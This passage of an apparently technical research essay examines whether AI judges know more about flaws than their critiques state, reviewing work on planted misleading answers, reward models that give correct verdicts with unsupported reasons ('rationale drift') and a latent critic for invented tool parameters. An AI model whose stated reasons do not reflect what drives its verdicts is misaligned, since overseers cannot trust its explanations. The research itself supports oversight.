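| Paper's name | Critiques per answer | How the procedure rates an answer |
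|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | A person judges the critique's validity and severity |
| C₈ | 8 | The model picks the critique with the highest helpfulness score, and a person judges it |
| C_h8 | 8 | A person sees all eight and uses the most severe valid one |
| C_m | 1 | The helpfulness score is the rating, with no person involved |
| C_m8 | 8 | The highest of the eight helpfulness scores is the rating |

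When a person checked the critiques, picking the best of eight worked better than writing one, but not as well as showing the person all eight. Even C_h8 seemed to fall short of the discriminator, although eight attempts and a human checker both favour the critique side. This is the paper's best evidence that the summarization gap doesn't come from asking for only one critique. In the four-sentence example, eight random objections would include the right one 90% of the time.

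C_m, which doesn't use a human checker, did about as well as C, so the checker may have contributed little on this task. Using eight critiques instead of one brought no clear improvement, and the results were noisy. C_m is the fairest comparison for the discriminator because both consist of one model's scores. But C_m can be low either because the model fails to describe the flaw or because it describes the flaw and then fails to rate the description highly.

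### Honest and misleading answers by the same labeler

The paper's appendix contains a test that removes the author cue and doesn't rely on labelers to find the flaws. A labeler answered a question honestly, then wrote a second answer with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The discriminator chose the answer with the lower critiqueability score. For the critique method, the largest model wrote N critiques of each answer, and the method chose the answer whose best critique had the lower helpfulness score. Increasing N helped, but the critique method never matched the discriminator and seemed to level off below it.

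The same person wrote both answers, so the discriminator can't have done better by recognising a careless labeler. This rules out the paper's own explanation for the summarization gap, at least for this test. But the model may still have been able to put the flaws into words.

Saunders and colleagues warn that the helpfulness score may favour nit-picks over severe flaws, and their printed samples suggest that it does. One question is about what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the honest answer, soldiers came to take her father, and in the misleading one they came to take her mother. The model's critique of the misleading answer pointed out that it was the father, which is the planted flaw, and the model gave this critique a helpfulness score of 0.74. It gave 0.77 to a complaint that the honest answer leaves out her father's gloves. With those scores, the procedure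 would keep the misleading answer even though the model had identified its flaw.

In five of the ten printed pairs, the highest-scoring critique that a labeler used was of the honest answer. Ten pairs are weak evidence, especially because the paper includes only pairs in which labelers used at least one critique of each answer, and an unused critique may have scored higher. But critiques from the same model clearly helped people find planted flaws. Labelers who saw eight critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone.

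Several cues also remain on the discriminator's side:

- The misleading answer is shorter in eight of the ten pairs, equally long in one and longer in one. In two pairs it consists only of the words "No answer".
- Some misleading answers are edited copies of the honest one, and the edit can show. One inserts a remark that a man was reckless "before he moved into a silver bus".
- Others make a sweeping claim, such as "Earthquakes can't be predicted."
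- A false statement can be implausible on its face, such as one about a ministry preventing crimes by judges.

Length is hard to classify because the same omission can make an answer both misleading and shorter. One answer about the Isle of Man Treasury is misleading because its writer deleted the last sentence, which mentions the Treasury's many other duties. A discriminator could choose correctly by reading the article or by counting words, but only reading the article would give it anything to put in a critique.

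The k formula isn't useful for the printed samples because only one pair has a longer misleading answer. But OpenAI released the full dataset, so a tester could start by checking how often the longer answer is the honest one. A tester could also check for traces of editing. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code, and trained separate discriminators to predict which programs had been tampered with. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, though they might have been detecting the bugs instead of the editing. Asking each labeler to also make a harmless edit of the honest answer, matched in length to the misleading one, would distinguish detecting flaws from detecting edits.

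## Training the model to give reasons and seeing whether the gap closes

Recalculating the gap can show that a discriminator has information about a flaw beyond the known cues, but not that the model could put this information into words. The most direct way to test this is to train the model to write better critiques and see whether the gap closes.

If the discriminator has information about the flaw, critique training should turn some of it into valid critiques, mainly of answers the discriminator already marked down correctly. A discriminator that relies on cues has no such information, so if it must give reasons but is rewarded only for correct verdicts, we expect it to give plausible reasons that name no real flaw.

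Only part of this prediction distinguishes between the two explanations. Rewarding only verdicts doesn't train a model to state the flaw, so its reasons may get worse even if its verdicts do depend on the flaw. Valid critiques are more informative, but they may come from a skill the model has just learned in training.

### Rewarding the right differences

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation of two answers before choosing one. The evaluation has four stages:

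1. **Differences.** The model lists up to six differences, quotes both answers, and marks each difference as material or immaterial.
2. **Rubric.** It turns the material differences into two to five rules that a reader could check, without mentioning either answer.
3. **Evaluation.** It applies each rule to both answers and records a winner or a tie.
4. **Judgment.** It weighs these results in at most 60 words and picks an answer.

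A difference is material if it changes how useful the answer is, for example because a fact is wrong or something the user asked for is missing. Length and decorative formatting are normally immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. In the bridge summaries, the opening date would be a material difference, but the fuller sentences would not.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples. It drafted each rubric from the list of differences without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent rules in defense of a favorite. The researchers discarded examples that picked the wrong winner or misquoted an answer. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate 50,000 of the rest, and then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the models sometimes got wrong. The reward is a product:

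reward = verdict × match

The verdict term is 1 if the model picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. The match term is the share of the reference evidence that the model's claims recover. This evidence is the larger model's material differences and rules for the same pair. Another language model scores each match from 0 to 1. Each claim can match only one reference item, so a vague remark can't count several times. If there are K reference items, only the model's first K claims count, so it can't gain by padding its list.

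Suppose there are four reference items and the model makes six claims. Of the first four claims, two are full matches, one is a half match and one is not a match. The match term is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The model scores 0.625 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this reward separately on the 8B model. The "unsupported" column gives the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this share spurious correctness.

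| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Plus reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Plus verdict and match added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Plus the product, with no limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Plus the product, without one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
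| Plus the complete reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Adding the two terms works less well than multiplying them, probably because adding gives a model some reward for sensible comments even when it picks the wrong answer. Without the limit on claims, the model listed 8.1 differences on average, more than the six its instructions allow.

The complete version averages 81.1% over the two benchmarks, the highest average of any open-source reward model in Chen and colleagues' table, though four models in the table score higher on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues say that it surpasses all open-source reward models, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had already reported 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench for a reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B, and 97.8% and 96.0% for its best model. These models return a score without reasons. The best one chose correctly in 97.6% of RM-Bench's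 easy pairs and 93.5% of its hard ones, a cue effect of only about two points. A discriminator can evidently become accurate and nearly unaffected by style without learning to give reasons, so RightDiff's gains in accuracy are weak evidence that its training taught the model to put into words what it already knew.

The paper doesn't give separate results for easy and hard pairs, so we can't calculate RightDiff's cue effect. Its evidence that RightDiff resists length bias comes from a different experiment, in which RightDiff supplied the preferences for training a chat model. Chen and colleagues argue that models trained with other reward sources do worse once the benchmark, AlpacaEval, corrects for length. In their table, the win rate of the model trained with RightDiff falls from 47.1% to 42.5% under this correction, while four of the six competitors' win rates rise. The RightDiff-trained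 model still has the highest corrected win rate, but that doesn't show that RightDiff ignores length.

### What rationale drift shows

Chen and colleagues found that when they rewarded only the verdict, the model's reasons got worse, which they call "rationale drift". Over 200 training steps, the verdict-only version earned about as much reward for its verdicts as the complete version, but its match score fell steadily. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, its accuracy went from 74.5% before reinforcement learning to 75.1% after, while its recall of the reference reasons fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to guess from surface cues.

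In their data, the stated reasons moved away from the reference, which fits this conclusion but doesn't demonstrate it. They never changed an answer's length or formatting to see whether the verdict changed too. The 1.7-point drop on RM-Bench is what we would expect from a model that relies more on style, but it could have other causes.

One possible explanation for the drop in recall is that the verdict-only model wrote less. It listed 2.5 differences per pair instead of 3.2, a 22% decrease, and its recall on HelpSteer3 fell by 21%. If each difference it listed was as likely as before to match the reference, the shorter lists would explain the whole drop. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different sets of pairs. The model may still use reasons that it stopped listing when it was no longer rewarded for them.

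The reference reasons are also a problem. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as human-verified, but people supplied the preferences, and Qwen models wrote the lists of differences, including those for HelpSteer3. Since the complete reward is higher when a model's reasons match such lists, part of the gain in recall may come from imitating Qwen more closely. *R-Align* has a similar problem, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest rate of unsupported verdicts of all the judges tested. It may be the best judge, but we can't tell from this design.

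#### Stronger evidence from human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. The researchers had GPT-5 split the explanations people had written for HelpSteer3 into separate points, then measured how many of these points each model recovered. Every model had to give the same number of reasons, so shorter lists can't explain a difference in their scores.

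Training on verdicts alone lowered recovery from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for matching the human reasons, again by multiplication, raised recovery on HelpSteer3 to 37.2% and almost eliminated the one-sided praise.

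One of their examples shows a correct verdict with poor reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first omits the game's name and exceeds 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but because its ads are clearly labelled, use emoji and are described as "Under 100 Characters", a claim o3-mini accepted without checking.

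Training a model on verdicts alone doesn't always increase its rate of unsupported verdicts. When Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way, the rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for the 14B model but fell from 45.8% to 44.6% for the 8B model.

Where drift does occur, the small number of possible verdicts probably contributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can easily guess which of two answers is better but can hardly guess the answer to an open math problem. In the paper's tests, flawed reasoning almost never led to a right answer in math. When the task was to judge pairs, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a specialized 7B reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so some of these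 critiques may have named other real flaws.

Rewarding only the reasons can also separate them from the verdicts. When Wang, Liu and colleagues did this, the model's verdicts stopped following from what it had written. Reasons and verdicts can therefore change independently. A tester shouldn't assume that a model trained on verdicts is writing the best critiques it can, because that training may have widened the gap.

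### A critic that names the invented detail

In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tried to turn a model's internal uncertainty into a short critique. They studied AI agents that operate software by filling in the parameters of a command. A value counts as an error if the user neither supplied nor implied it. For example, if a user says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for a date it made up, the date is an error even if it is convenient.

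Their detector, the Latent Critic, is an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how the agent's model processes text. The unmodified model writes the command while the adapted copy processes the same text. A special marker at the end of the command then prompts the copy to write a label, which is "ok", "wrong_tool" or, for example, "ungrounded: date". Training adjusts only the adapter, and only the marker and label count toward the loss.

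The researchers also trained an external judge, a separate model of similar size, on the same 16,000 examples with the same labels and adapter settings. The judge is a useful control because it reads the conversation and command without using the agent's internal states. The figures below are AUROCs for detecting invented values.

| Agent and test | Latent Critic | External judge | Simple probe on the unmodified agent |
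|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unseen tools | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-4B, different benchmark | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.616 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unseen tools | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.833 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, different benchmark | 0.649 | 0.630 | 0.514 |

The critic clearly outperforms the judge with the Qwen agent. With the Llama agent, the differences are smaller than their standard errors of about 0.03.

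#### Length as a possible cue

Longer commands contain more invented values in this dataset, so length could have helped the detectors. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh checked this by sorting the commands into four groups of equal size:

| Length in characters | Share flawed | Latent Critic | External judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 60.8% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58.4% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
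| 174–853 | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The critic did about equally well in every group. In the longest tenth of commands, its score fell to 0.865 and the judge's to 0.803, but that tenth contained only 31 commands.

They also report that the critic's errors barely correlate with any output feature they examined (at most 0.091 in absolute value), while the judge's errors correlate with length at 0.173. This is weaker evidence than the table, because a detector can rely entirely on length without its errors correlating with length. Suppose 40% of short commands and 60% of long ones are flawed. A rule that flags every long command misjudges 40% of the short commands and 40% of the long ones, so its errors have no correlation with length. Reliance on length is a less likely explanation for the table's scores within each group, because commands in the same group have similar lengths, at least in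 the first three groups.

Searching the conversation for the value wouldn't be enough either, because about half of the invented values appeared somewhere in it, as 1913 does in the article about the bridge. This search had an AUROC of only 0.670.

#### Naming the error or signaling doubt

The critic named exactly the right parameters 83.8% of the time for the Qwen agent and 80.7% for the Llama agent, compared with 70.6% and 77.1% for the judge. Some of these successes required no skill at locating errors, because a command with one parameter leaves only one name to give. The critic also gives no explanation, but for this kind of error the parameter name is nearly a complete critique. If the critic names a date parameter, for example, a person can check the conversation to see whether the user ever gave a date.

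A further experiment tests whether naming the faulty parameter helps the agent recover. The critic blocked faulty commands, and the agent received either a general error message or one that named the parameter. The agent recovered in 23.9% of cases with the general message and 37.0% with the specific one. On the other benchmark, the figures were 20.0% and 29.3%. The critiques therefore carry usable information about the error beyond a general warning.

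It is less clear that this information was already in the agent. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh argue that the adapter amplifies an existing signal. They found that a simple probe scored 0.915 on the different benchmark when it read the adapted copy's internal states and 0.616 when it read the original agent's. But the same result would occur if the adapter had learned to compare the command with the conversation. This is plausible because the adapter alters the model's attention, which controls how the model relates one part of a text to another. The judge also learned most of the task from the same examples without the agent's states.

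In another experiment, the researchers copied the critic's internal state at the marker from a run with an invented value into a run without one. The critic then reported an invented value 96% of the time. They take this as evidence that the critic doesn't depend on surface text. But the effect was strongest late in the network, where the state may already contain the verdict, even if the critic based that verdict on surface text.

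Even the comparison with the judge doesn't isolate the agent's private information. A language model computes its internal states from the text so far, so the same model would compute the same states when reading the finished command. The critic has the agent's own way of processing the text, which the judge lacks, and the judge is also a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. A cleaner test, along the lines of *Masked by Consensus*, would compare each critic's performance on its own agent's commands with its performance on the other agent's.

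### Revealing old knowledge or teaching a new skill

RightDiff's results on HelpSteer3 look like a gap closing. Multiplying accuracy by the rate of unsupported verdicts gives the share of all pairs in which the model picked the right answer without a matching reason:

| Version of the 8B model | Correct verdicts | Correct but unsupported, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to list differences, no training | 68.2% | 18.8% |
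| After imitation | 74.5% | 8.0% |
| After reward for verdicts alone | 75.1% | 16.9% |
| After the complete reward | 77.7% | 3.6% |

The verdict and the reasons come from the same written evaluation, so there is no separate score to compare the critiques with, and the table doesn't measure the discrimination–critique gap. It also doesn't show that the model already knew the reasons before training. Most of the improvement came from imitating a model with about 50 times as many parameters, which is an effective way to learn to find errors. Accuracy also rose by 9.5 points, so the training did more than add reasons to verdicts the model was already getting right.

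#### A matched model without the signal

To test whether critique training teaches the model to recognize flaws or reveals what it already knew, the tester can train two discriminators from the same base model on the same answers. The first is trained on correct labels. For the second, the tester shuffles the labels of answers with wrong dates and their corrected versions, then confirms that the model performs at chance on pairs that differ only in the date. Both models then get the same critique training.

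Suppose both models identify the wrong date in 20% of flawed summaries before this training, and afterwards the first does so in 65% and the second in 50%. The second model's 30-point gain shows what the training can achieve without a useful signal in the discriminator. At most 15 points of the first model's 45-point gain therefore come from information its discriminator had learned. If the two models improve equally, the result is ambiguous, because both may have been able to compare dates since their original training.

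The tester should also check which summaries receive the new valid critiques. If training reveals knowledge the model already had, these critiques should be concentrated among the summaries that the discriminator had already ranked correctly. Obvious errors would produce the same pattern, since they are easier both to rank and to describe, so the pattern counts as evidence only if it is stronger than in the second model.

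#### Unseen kinds of flaw

Training a model to critique wrong dates teaches it to look for wrong dates. The tester can train it on dates and omissions, then test it on another kind of flaw that the discriminator already detects, such as reversed cause and effect. If the model has learned to disclose what it knows, its critiques of those flaws should improve too.

Neither main experiment does quite this. The Latent Critic was tested on new tools and a new benchmark, but the flaw was still an invented value. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a new subject, creative writing. Training on human reasons raised recovery there only from 23.9% to 25.3%, compared with a rise of 12 points on HelpSteer3. This suggests the model mostly learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. It could also have noticed flaws in the creative writing without knowing which ones the annotators would consider important.

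#### Checkers who don't know the verdict

Checkers who know that the dataset marks an answer as flawed may accept a weak critique of it, so they should see the article, the answer and the critique, but not the verdict or the label. Some critiques should be of sound answers, to identify checkers who accept every critique.

An automatic checker is unreliable at judging critiques unless it can compare them with a human critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labeled themselves. GPT-5-mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly and 86% of the time when it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique. The comparison still penalizes valid critiques that the human didn't think of, so people should review the mismatches.

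#### When the gap stays open

If critique training doesn't narrow the gap, the model may know no more about the flaws than it already states, or the training may have failed to bring out what it knows. For example, a reward like RightDiff's gives no credit for a real flaw that the reference list leaves out. There may also be too few training examples, or they may describe flaws in terms that don't fit what the model has detected.

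A tester can measure how well critique training brings out what a model knows by first teaching the model new facts. They could teach it the opening dates of a hundred invented bridges, confirm with direct questions that it has learned them, and leave those bridges out of the critique training. They would then ask the trained model to critique summaries that give wrong dates for the bridges, without an article to check them against. If the model mentions few of these errors, the training fails to bring out even known knowledge, so a gap that remains on other flaws is little evidence that the discriminator relies on cues. If it mentions most of them, a remaining gap is stronger evidence against hidden knowledge of those other flaws, although a wrong date is easier to put into words than many of them.
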